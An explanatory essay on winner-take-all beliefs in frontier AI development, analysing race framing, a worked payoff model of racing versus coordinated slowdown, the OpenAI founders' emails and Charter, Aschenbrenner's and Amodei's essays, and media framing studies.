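# Winner-take-all beliefs among AI engineers and their effect on views of safety

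## What winner-take-all beliefs are and what they would predict

A winner-take-all belief about AI is the belief that the first developer of a very advanced system will gain most of the benefit or power, and that coming second is worth little. Many people hold some version of it at the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. According to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the dominant story in Washington is also that whoever reaches AGI first gains a durable and possibly permanent lead. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people at most intellectual work, though definitions vary.

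The belief bears on safety because care takes time. A developer that tests a model for three more months, or holds it back, may lose ground to one that does neither. That delay looks ruinous if second place is worth little, but minor if second place is nearly as good as first. Someone who believes in a winner-take-all contest will not necessarily oppose slowing down, because the belief combines several claims, and some of them give as much reason to slow down together as to speed up alone.

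### Five claims inside one belief

Someone who says that "we have to get there first" usually means all of these at once:

1. The prize is huge.
2. Whoever reaches it first keeps it.
3. A rival is really racing for it.
4. The rival's victory would be very bad.
5. Slowing down forfeits the prize.

Other writers divide these beliefs differently. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists four assumptions behind the view that a country should race: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it can dominate everyone else, national security depends on who controls it, and some other actor is racing or soon will be. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, complains that people usually argue only about whether to race and don't examine the other premises.

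Hardly anyone in the industry disputes that AI could be enormously valuable. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites estimates of its economic value that run to $17.1–25.6 trillion a year. But many companies could share that value. For the first developer to keep it, being ahead has to help that developer extend its lead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, describes how that might happen. More computing power allows more experiments, which yield better algorithms, and the resulting models help to build their successors. *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, an essay on the economics of the labs, accepts that the race is real and the technology's potential staggering, but calls the first-mover monopoly a mirage.

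Whether a rival is racing depends on its intentions, and the evidence about those is weaker than the rhetoric suggests. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Mateusz points out, following the journalist Garrison Lovely, that the commission cited no evidence that China's government wanted AGI to gain a decisive advantage over the United States. Anthropic's paper describes the Chinese Communist Party as highly motivated to make China the leading AI power, and cites tens of billions of dollars of state money. Both could be right, because a government can want to lead an important industry without seeking world domination.

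The harm from a rival's victory would depend on who the rival is. Anthropic argues against a Chinese lead on the grounds that repression has always needed human enforcers and powerful AI may remove that need. That argument has no obvious counterpart in a contest between two American companies.

The claim that slowing down forfeits the prize doesn't specify who slows down. A slowdown can be unilateral, where one company or country slows while the others carry on, or coordinated, where the main developers slow together under terms that each can check. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which attacked a proposed ban on superintelligence by warning that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". This warning has force against a unilateral slowdown but barely applies to a coordinated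 one. Grace (2026) also doubts the claim's premise, arguing in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish developer.

### Companies, states and inevitability

The belief has a commercial version, in which one company takes the market, and a national version, in which one state takes power. People switch between the two, but they differ in what happens to the loser. A company that comes second in a large market can still make a great deal of money and try again with its next product. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remark that there is no such thing as a GDP race, because a race needs a goal state, a point at which it is over. Domination of all rivals would be such a point, unlike a larger market share.

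Race framing, which describes AI development as a contest with a finish line, winners and losers, is a poor guide to who holds winner-take-all beliefs. In its paper, Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and prefers to speak of an ongoing contest for advantage. But it also wants democracies to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, which keeps most of the belief without the finish line. National-security framing, which presents AI development as a way of defending a country against rival states, needs the same caution. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) stress that wanting a general technological lead over China does not commit anyone to a race for superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They took wanting such a lead to be the dominant view in American politics at the time.

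The two versions can also merge, and an engineer could fear a rival company for much the same reason that an official fears a rival state. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility that a developer whose systems can replace human workers gains a large economic advantage and then uses it to gain stable control. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports on an essay in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, lists AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments.

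The belief that AGI is inevitable concerns whether the technology arrives, while the winner-take-all belief concerns who benefits when it does. Someone who thinks that AGI is coming regardless, and that everyone will have it within months of the first developer, has no reason to hurry, while someone who thinks the first developer gains everything may decide that governments should stop anyone from building it. Belief in inevitability mostly affects which remedies people will consider. Katzke and Futerman describe advocates of racing as believing that the race will happen anyway and that attempts at cooperation may be dangerously naive. In contrast, Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable and that regulation changes what companies find profitable.

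### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced a term for the extreme form of the national version. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources that is "sufficient to enable [its holder] to achieve complete world domination".

This is a very high bar. EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the bar changes over time, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. It also distinguishes being able to destroy the world from being able to rule it. Mateusz cites Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents but did not get the governments it wanted.

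An AI developer could clear the bar by advancing fast enough. Katzke and Futerman set two conditions. The jump in military capability must come too fast for other states to match with their own projects, and it must defeat nuclear deterrence, since a state that can still retaliate has not lost. A gradual improvement would let rivals keep pace, and an advance they saw coming would give them time to threaten or attack the project before it was finished. In the online reading group *Superintelligence 7* (2014), led by Katja Grace, the researcher Paul Christiano calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries even if its productivity rose a thousandfold. Christiano saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional unless capabilities jumped quickly. Budgets are far larger now, so a leading lab would need a smaller multiple, but it would still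 have to achieve it quickly.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, describe how such a jump could happen. AI systems take over research tasks, which in effect enlarges the research workforce. The larger workforce builds better systems, which enlarge it further. This loop accelerates if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1, because the growth in the workforce then more than offsets the increasing difficulty of new discoveries. It fades if r is below 1. The central estimates that Chan and colleagues cite lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation, and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A three-month lead would then equal two and a half years of progress at today's rate. Leopold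 Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, relies on this reasoning when he claims that a lead of "mere months could be decisive" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025).

Several things could prevent a decisive lead. Experiments need computing power, a frontier training run can take three months or more, and ideas and capabilities may spread to rivals. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the data behind r are limited and that such spread could help preserve checks on power. On this evidence, a decisive lead is a real possibility, but engineers are far from being able to treat it as known.

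### A worked example

Suppose someone does hold the belief. What should they think about slowing down? The numbers below are an illustration. Nobody estimated them.

In a race between two developers, each values winning at 100, a catastrophe at 0, and a win by its rival at L. A developer with winner-take-all beliefs gives L a low value because it expects no benefit from second place. L is lower still if the developer expects its rival to do harm after winning. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls the outcome of the AGI race "fatal for the loser", which puts L close to 0.

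If both developers race, there is a 20% chance of catastrophe, and otherwise each has an even chance of winning. Racing is then worth 0.8 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × L), or 40 + 0.4L. A developer that slows alone cuts the chance of catastrophe to 10%, but its chance of winning if catastrophe is avoided also drops to 10%. If both slow, the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and otherwise each still has an even chance of winning.

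| Choice | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of winning otherwise | Value | L = 0 | L = 50 | L = 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 20% | 50% | 40 + 0.4L | 40 | 60 | 76 |
| Slow alone | 10% | 10% | 9 + 0.81L | 9 | 49.5 | 81.9 |
| Slow together | 10% | 50% | 45 + 0.45L | 45 | 67.5 | 85.5 |

Racing beats slowing alone when L is below about 76, because 40 + 0.4L is then greater than 9 + 0.81L. Slowing together beats racing by 5 + 0.05L, which is positive at every L from 0 to 100. So the belief predicts that engineers will oppose a unilateral slowdown but not a coordinated one. An engineer's view of slowing alone can also depend on the rival. One who puts L at 80 for a competing American lab and at 10 for Beijing should accept slowing alone against the lab but not against Beijing.

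The example also shows how a believer can knowingly accept a frightening risk. At L = 0, racing is twice as dangerous as slowing alone but still worth more than four times as much. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts similar reasoning from officials, who might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seems unacceptable.

The threshold of 76 depends heavily on the numbers chosen. If a lone slowdown preserved a 40% chance of winning, racing would be better only for L below about 29. If a lone slowdown did nothing to reduce the danger, because the rival's system was just as likely to cause the catastrophe, racing would be better at every L below 100. People who agree about the stakes can therefore disagree about slowing alone, because they disagree about how much it reduces the chance of winning or the risk of catastrophe.

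The case for slowing together assumes that the pact halves the risk and leaves the odds even. A developer that is already ahead may not accept the second assumption. If it has a 70% chance of winning the race, racing is worth 56 + 0.24L, and a pact that brought it back to even odds would be worse than racing for any L below about 52. In this way, a winner-take-all belief can still produce opposition to coordination, more among leaders than laggards.

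A pact to slow down also gives each side a reason to cheat. If one side races while the other keeps to the pact, the table's figures for slowing alone imply that the cheater has a 90% chance of winning and a 10% chance of catastrophe, for an expected value of 81 + 0.09L. That is better than honest slowing at every L below 100. A believer should therefore want a coordinated slowdown but distrust any version without inspection. Someone who objects that "they would cheat" is objecting to the pact's enforcement, and may be willing to sign a pact that can be enforced.

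Two simplifications in the example matter more than the exact figures. It assumes that somebody will build the technology, and it treats L and the chance of catastrophe as independent. Katzke and Futerman argue that the two are linked, because the explosive progress that would make a lead decisive is also the kind in which people are most likely to lose control of the system. If so, the people who believe most strongly in winner-take-all should also be among the most frightened. Fuller models by Abraham and colleagues and by Roussel and colleagues relax some of the other assumptions.

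At least one executive's stated position fits the example. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) calls for pacing, the 2026 word for deliberately controlling the speed of frontier AI development without necessarily stopping it. Amodei commits Anthropic to take one step unilaterally, admitting outside evaluators. The steps that limit the rate of progress require other companies and governments to join. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) repeated that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that development should nonetheless slow down.

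### Why the belief is hard to study

That fit proves little, because Amodei runs a company with a great deal at stake. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when he called for everyone to slow down. Companies can also have an incentive to argue against restraint. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, OpenAI has argued that rules on the use of copyrighted material would hurt America in its race with China. Both statements may be sincere, but a cynic and a true believer in the same job would have published much the same words, so we cannot infer from the statements which kind of person made them.

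Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They kept participants anonymous by default, which helps with candour, and let them review their quotes before publication. They invited 182 people and 25 agreed. Ten of the 25 came through referrals and professional contacts, some of them from a training programme in AI safety. Interviews like these are good for learning how people reason, but they are a bad basis for estimating what share of a lab holds a given belief.

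Measuring what a lab's staff believe, however accurately, would not show how they came to believe it. A belief can become common in a workplace through selection, by attracting and keeping people who already hold it, or through persuasion, by changing the minds of people already there. An outside observer cannot tell the two apart. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, which is an example of selection. If staff at such a company favour safety work, they may have done so before they joined, rather than being persuaded by its essays and meetings. To distinguish selection from persuasion, a researcher would have to question the same people before they joined and again a few years later, including those who had since left.

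Views on safety may also influence whether people believe in a race. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. If the risk in the worked example is zero, slowing together is worth exactly as much as racing, 50 + 0.5L, so there is no reason to coordinate. Someone who starts out unworried can therefore start describing AI development as a race because they see no harm in it. Expectations about the technology can also affect both views. Someone who expects enormously powerful AI within a few years has reason to think both that the prize is vast and that the danger is grave. Across a whole lab, winner-take-all belief and support for safety work could therefore rise together, even if the belief by itself pushes people towards speed.

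It also matters who holds the belief. Executives are few, speak under their own names and decide what their companies release. Lab staff number in the thousands and have influence through what they build, what they sign and whether they stay. Academic researchers are easier to survey but mostly have no say over how fast any company moves. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, academics were more sceptical than frontier-lab researchers of explosive growth, which is the main support for winner-take-all beliefs. A survey of academics may well understate how common these beliefs are inside the labs.

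Ambiguous wording can spoil the comparison even when the right people answer. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reproduces a survey question about when "we" should build AGI, with four answers ranging from never to as fast as possible. A respondent who chose "Eventually, but not soon" might have wanted a treaty or wanted their own country to stop alone. In the worked example, anyone with an L below 76 should support the treaty but oppose stopping alone.

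## Essays and founding documents on being first

### The founders' emails

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. Since it would happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he proposed a Manhattan Project for AI whose results would belong to the world. OpenAI launched that December. The email became public because Musk later sued Altman, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes it with many other emails between the company's founders.

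Unlike Altman, Musk explained what would be wrong with Google winning. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind, the London lab that Google owned, was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be very bad because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He guessed that DeepMind's chance of success would pass 10% within two or three years, though perhaps not 50%. Those odds were enough for him to want "a high sense of urgency" at OpenAI. By January 2018 he was warning that without dramatic action everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance".

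In July 2017, Musk forwarded a newspaper article about Beijing's plans for AI and predicted that the Chinese "will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". Greg Brockman, another founder, agreed completely. He outlined a path in which OpenAI would be a non-profit until the end of 2017, a for-profit from 2018, and then a "government project", whose date he marked with question marks. The article was about China's industrial ambitions for 2030, and the unredacted part of the exchange contains no other evidence that Beijing was racing for AGI.

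Two months later the founders applied the argument to each other. They agreed about how much power a winner might have, but not about whom to trust with it. Musk wanted initial control of the planned for-profit company. Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, answered that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create one, and for the same reason they didn't want a structure that would allow Musk to do so. Musk called off the discussions within ten minutes. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* traces Altman's rise to chief executive to this struggle.

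Because the founders wrote these emails privately, they are better evidence of sincere belief than a public essay would be. But Altman was courting a backer in 2015, and the record is selective. The emails became public through a lawsuit and OpenAI's own blog posts, so the parties to a dispute chose much of what was released.

The belief made the founders more secretive. In January 2016 Sutskever considered a "hard takeoff", a very sudden jump in AI capability. He reasoned that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help any unscrupulous person who had enough hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as AI got closer, although sharing research was still useful for recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". Two years later Andrej Karpathy, who was working on AI for Musk at Tesla, gave a commercial reason for the same policy. He argued that Google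 could quickly copy any published advance and use it at greater scale, so an open lab that couldn't seriously compete might just be helping Google for free.

The founders were less consistent about racing itself. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," Brockman wrote in January 2018, adding that OpenAI was unwilling to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". In the same email he proposed growing from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020, and building custom chips and a massive data centre. He also believed OpenAI was on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years, and someone who expects that can plan to race and to be careful without seeing much conflict between them.

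The fear of irrelevance looks exaggerated in hindsight. At the end of 2018, Musk put OpenAI's chance of mattering next to Google at 0% unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. Its resources changed, and when it released ChatGPT in late 2022, it appeared to be far ahead of Google. Google was competitive again within about a year and a half. A follower with enough money had caught up twice in six years, which gives little support to the idea that the leader will stay ahead. People who hold that idea can answer that neither company had yet automated its own research.

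### A promise to stop competing

In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that late-stage AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It publicly promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years.

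OpenAI would not have made this promise if it thought second place was worthless. In the earlier worked example, L is the value of a rival's victory, and the Charter treats L as high when the rival has good values. OpenAI still kept the rest of the winner-take-all belief, holding that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough to influence AGI's effect on society.

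The promise binds OpenAI only when a rival is ahead, so OpenAI would not have to slow down if it were leading. OpenAI also judges whether the rival's values are good enough and works out the terms case by case. If two labs each had a better-than-even chance of success within two years, they could easily disagree about which was closer and therefore which should stop competing.

In the Charter, OpenAI expected safety and security concerns to reduce its ordinary publishing, but also expected to share more research on safety, policy and standards. An engineer could accept the whole document and favour secrecy about how to make models stronger but openness about how to make them safe.

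In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, its 2023 statement of strategy, OpenAI repeated its commitment to step aside for a rival, and the Charter still contained it in June 2026. But the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 leave it out, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* describes a broader shift of emphasis from long-term risk to economic and social effects.

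### "Situational Awareness"

*Situational Awareness* (June 2024) is a book-length series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and it makes the fullest case for winning that anyone from a frontier lab has published. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, whose job was to find ways of controlling systems smarter than people. He came to the race from safety research. The central chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, argues roughly as follows:

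1. Superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.
2. A lead of one to three years would therefore be decisive, even against a nuclear power, and a lead of months might be.
3. China can compete by building faster than the United States and stealing its algorithms.
4. A dictator with superintelligence could make the regime permanent and impose it on other countries.
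5. A treaty would not hold, because whoever broke it could gain a decisive advantage.
6. In a close race, nobody would have time for safety.

He concludes that the United States and its allies must build a lead of about two years, protect it from theft, and use part of it to make superintelligence safe. He makes all five claims of the winner-take-all belief, with almost no hedging.

Aschenbrenner's main evidence for a decisive lead is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. The war shows what a lead of that length can do against an army without nuclear weapons. To argue that a two-year lead in AI could produce a gap that large, Aschenbrenner relies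 on automated research and robot factories that don't exist yet, and he grants that unknown frictions could slow them down. On nuclear deterrence, he conjectures that better sensors might find submarines and that swarms of mouse-sized drones might sabotage missiles.

He has better evidence about China's ability to compete than about its intentions. Chinese factories could make chips with 7-nanometre features, which was good enough for the Nvidia A100, and he estimated that Huawei's AI chip gave a third to a half of the performance per dollar of Nvidia's. In a decade China had also added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. But he writes about what will happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party wakes up to AGI, which implies that China had not yet joined the race, even though he says Americans should assume an all-out Chinese effort.

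*Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the EA Forum, argues that Aschenbrenner's narrative is "performative" because treating AI as a matter of national defence makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. The objection is plausible but hard to test, because if China later starts a crash programme, both Aschenbrenner and his critics will have predicted it.

He calls treaties "fanciful", but his case against them is more careful than that word suggests. He argues that nuclear arms control in the 1980s was stable because both sides kept thousands of warheads and neither could gain much by cheating. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country could win by cheating. This argument applies the claim that slowing down forfeits the prize to coordinated slowdowns as well as unilateral ones. But he also expects the largest training clusters to need 100 gigawatts of power, and a cluster that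 size seems hard to hide. The stronger version of his worry is that a country could pause openly, keep its data centres, and restart them when it chose.

Aschenbrenner thinks the United States should offer its adversaries a deal once it is clearly going to win the race to superintelligence. It would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits, and they would give up their own superintelligence projects. China would then have to trust a promise that nobody could force the United States to keep. Aschenbrenner also expects the incentives for first strikes to be "tremendous" in this period, so a rival that foresaw the offer might attack before it came.

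In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the American government will take over the effort to build AGI in some form by 2027 or 2028. He thinks start-ups can't protect their models from Chinese spies, and he says "random CEOs" should not command the most powerful weapon ever made. Sutskever and Brockman made a similar argument to Musk in 2017, but they wanted to divide control of a company, while Aschenbrenner wants the leading labs to merge under the state.

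He rejects an indefinite pause and criticises people he calls "doomers". But he would accept a six-month delay during an intelligence explosion, or moving a large share of computing power to alignment research, if the United States were far enough ahead. He wants much more secrecy about algorithms, because a leak would destroy the lead that is supposed to make the delay possible.

### Amodei's essays, 2024 to 2026

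Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is mostly about what AI could do for health, poverty and growth. Amodei also argues that AI does not naturally favour democracy, that autocracies could use it for repression and conquest, and that a temporary lead might become a lasting one. He therefore proposes an "entente strategy" in which democracies would scale up quickly, keep advanced chips from their adversaries, and use the resulting lead to gain military superiority. They would then share AI's benefits with countries that supported them, until even their adversaries preferred to join.

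He called this a guess and gave little evidence for it beyond the general case that AI will be powerful. He was worried about autocracy, and in that essay he did not present the lead as a way to gain time for safety. He also did not claim that one company would win everything. He expected markets to keep lowering the cost of valuable technologies, at least in rich countries. North (2025), in *RDN on Dario 110125*, a sceptical commentary, replies that technology is rapidly creating plutocrats, some of whose empires already dominate their sectors.

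The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, called the entente strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. His main reason was that nobody knows how to control AGI. The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but he argued that both sides lose this one if either one builds AGI. On that view, finishing first is worth as little as finishing second.

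Amodei wrote about China again in January 2025, in an essay on DeepSeek and export controls. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just released a cheap and capable reasoning model. Amodei disagreed with the many people who took this as proof that America's restrictions on chip sales had failed. He estimated that an earlier DeepSeek model roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, at a cost in line with the normal fall in prices. He wrote that AI smarter than nearly all people at nearly everything would need millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027.

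If China got those chips, there would be two AI powers, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and industry into military uses. If it didn't, the United States and its allies would lead alone, and because AI can help to build better AI, they might keep that lead for a long time. He concluded that export controls mattered more than ever. The figures on cost and chips support his claim that hardware was still the bottleneck, but they don't show that a lead would last, which he presented only as a possibility. He stressed that he was criticizing China's government, not DeepSeek's researchers. The essay has very little about the danger that AI might escape control.

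A year later, Amodei makes that danger central in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), where he asserts all five claims together. He argues that powerful AI could be one to two years away and that AI already speeds up the building of its successors at Anthropic, so the leader might gain a "runaway advantage". He considers China the autocracy most likely to catch up, and says nuclear weapons may not protect other countries from it. He allows that all of this could be wrong, but he is firmer that stopping the technology, or even substantially slowing it, is "fundamentally untenable", because other companies would carry on, and if every company in the democracies stopped, the autocracies would not.

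His evidence is much stronger for some claims than for others. He can support the claim of fast progress with a decade of scaling laws, the finding that AI systems improve predictably with more computing power, and with engineers at his own company who hand almost all their coding to AI. He cites the same feedback loop for the runaway advantage, but has no measurement of whether it lets leaders pull away from followers. He rules out a deal with the autocracies in a few sentences, because he sees no meaningful way to enforce one. Elsewhere in the essay he calls chips and chip-making tools the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI and says that China is several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity. If withholding chips can hold China back for years, offering them or threatening to withhold them might also help enforce an agreement. He sees some chance of global restraint on AI-assisted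 biological weapons, since dictators fear bioterrorism too.

He admits that building AI carefully is "in genuine tension with the need for democratic nations to stay ahead". He proposes denying China chips for a few years so that democracies can "spend" that buffer on building AI more carefully, with a common legal framework to restrain their own companies. He calls this a slight moderation. When he called for pacing later in 2026, his view of China had hardly changed since 2024 but his view of slowing down had changed a lot, so his view of China can't have determined his view of slowing down.

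### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both argue that a long enough lead in the race allows for caution. A country that is two years ahead, rather than two months, can stop for six months and still win. The logic is sound and fits the earlier worked example.

But a lead can come from speeding up or from holding the rival back, and the two affect safety differently. The figures below are invented and show the number of months from today until each side could finish a dangerous system.

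| Case | Leader could finish | Rival finishes | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 36 | 6 |
| Leader speeds up | 24 | 36 | 12 |
| Leader speeds up and rival copies it | 24 | 30 | 6 |
| Rival is held back | 30 | 42 | 12 |

To finish first, the leader must complete its safety work by the time the rival finishes, at month 36. Speeding up doubles the lead but doesn't change that deadline. If the rival copies the faster methods, the deadline moves up to month 30, the lead is no bigger than before, and everyone has six fewer months for safety work. Slowing the rival down doubles the lead and extends the deadline by six months.

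The argument is therefore a good one for guarding secrets, and perhaps for restricting chips, but a weaker one for building faster. Both men want all three. One benefit of speed is that the leader spends more of its time with an advanced system to study. OpenAI said in 2023 that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. If most useful safety research is only possible near the end, twelve months with a nearly finished system may be worth more than twelve months earlier on.

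A national lead over China does not by itself give an individual company room to slow down. A lab that is two years ahead of China but two months ahead of the next American company can pause for only two months before a competitor catches up. Aschenbrenner notes that Western labs would have to coordinate before they could use their lead to slow down, which is one of his reasons for a single government project. Amodei expects commercial competition to make it increasingly hard to focus on the risk of losing control, and thinks only legislation can fix that. He also reports that American policymakers had largely rejected even modest proposals for such legislation.

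The lead over China may also be too small to leave time for safety. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) credits Aschenbrenner with foreseeing the boom in investment but says he was wrong to predict a lasting American advantage in algorithms. It puts two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max, about three to six months behind the best proprietary ones. This estimate covers only released models, and American labs may have better unreleased ones. Still, a three-to-six-month lead is closer to the two months that Aschenbrenner says leave "no margin at all for safety" than to the two years he wants, and the six-month delay he imagines would use up all of it.

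The best reply to the argument that a lead leaves time for safety work is that people who believe in a decisive advantage have a standing reason not to use even a large lead that way. If a few months might settle who dominates the world, each month given to safety seems to help the rival, and because the rival works in secret, the leader can never be sure how much of its lead remains. Aschenbrenner imagines a case in which the safety measurements look ambiguous and a three-month delay might help, but intelligence arrives that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. He gives no rule for what the leader should do, and only hopes that a government chain of command would take the decision more seriously than a start-up would. Amodei likewise wants the democracies to use their buffer only while going fast enough to "comfortably" win. Neither essay specifies in advance how many months the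 leader would give up, or what test result would make it do so.

Defenders can answer that a lead never used to slow down is no worse than a tie, and that if agreement with China is impossible, even an unreliable chance to slow down is worth having. This argument is reasonable if making AI safe takes six months or a year. If it takes ten years, as someone with Tegmark's doubts about control might fear, no realistic lead is long enough, and only an agreement can provide enough time. Much of the disagreement between the two camps depends on how long safety will take, and none of these essays offers a serious way to estimate that.

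### Who read these texts

The founders' emails show that the people who chose OpenAI's first staff already held the belief. Hardly anyone saw the emails until 2024, so they can't have spread it among engineers when they were written. The Charter had a wider audience. In a draft announcement that Altman sent to Musk in March 2019, when the new for-profit company had about 100 people, OpenAI said that all employees and investors sign an agreement putting the Charter ahead of their financial interests. Signing was a term of the job, so it doesn't show that an employee worried about racing or would have wanted OpenAI to stand down.

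In his 2026 essay, Amodei thanks "very many of the staff at Anthropic" for comments on drafts, which is direct evidence that people inside a frontier lab read it. Since their comments could also change the text, the essay may reflect what staff thought as much as it shaped their thinking. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged that the essay was aimed at someone who knows the basics but hasn't thought much about them, which doesn't seem to describe an Anthropic engineer.

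*Situational Awareness* quickly attracted attention outside the labs. Within three weeks, Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) condensed it into a numbered list for a general audience, and in August Kannegieter (2024) challenged its assumptions in the national-security publication Lawfare. This coverage does not show how many engineers read the essays or agreed with them.

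Tegmark wrote in 2024 that the entente strategy was gaining support among national-security, AI-safety and technology people, some of whom privately called it "crush China". He has also described a growing split in the AI safety community, in which one camp holds that superintelligence is inevitable and that its own side had better build it first. Altman wrote nearly the same words to Musk in 2015. Tegmark is reporting his impressions of a camp he opposes, and he may notice it more than others would.

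In *V. Parting Thoughts*, Aschenbrenner claims that the smartest people in the field had already converged on his position, which would mean that he was writing down a consensus. Yet in *IV. The Project*, he recalls that most of his San Francisco friends were surprised when he raised the idea of a government takeover. They hadn't considered it, but most found it obvious once they did. If he remembers those conversations correctly, he persuaded a few people, although his friends weren't a random sample of engineers and may have agreed because they were his friends.

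## What companies told governments and the press about China

AI companies talked about China to people who could fund or regulate them, in testimony, lobbying submissions and advertisements. These documents are public and dated, so researchers can trace which companies invoked a race with China and what they wanted in return.

### Race framing in the press

Two studies from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) measured how often journalists described AI as a competition. For *Mainframes*, the first study, researchers searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs between 2012 and 2019. They counted any description of AI development as a race between two or more actors, including companies, so "arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent" qualified. They then coded whether the writer or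 speaker was trying to motivate a change, explain the world or criticise the framing.

The number of articles that framed AI development as a race grew over the period, but their share of AI coverage peaked in 2015, two years before China published its national AI plan. Most uses of the framing were explanatory. Among Americans, people in the tech sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense most often used it to push for change.

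For the second study, CSET researchers searched more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020 in LexisNexis, a news database. They compared four frames for AI: a competition, killer robots, an economic gold rush and the end of work. In 2020 the competition frame appeared roughly as often as the other three combined. Outlets for general readers had converged on it, while specialist foreign-policy outlets had become more varied. The researchers suggest that general readers may have picked up the idea from foreign-policy writers, whose views hardened between 2012 and 2015. The timing fits, though both groups could have been reacting to the same events.

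Competition was the most common of the four political frames, but more than 95% of the articles used none of them. If competition made up about half of the rest, it appeared in at most one article in 40. The counts don't separate a race with China from other competition, and they end two years before ChatGPT's release.

### From Beijing's plan to the chip controls

The fullest account of the later period is *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, which traces how tech companies used the race with China to seek export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. It follows advertisements, white papers and hearings instead of counting words. A history like this can establish that companies made the argument repeatedly, but not how much of their lobbying relied on it. One of the four retells the main episodes in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold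 Washington an AI race*. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder is the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has a part in the story.

In 2017, China's State Council set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American defence circles noticed at once. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race.

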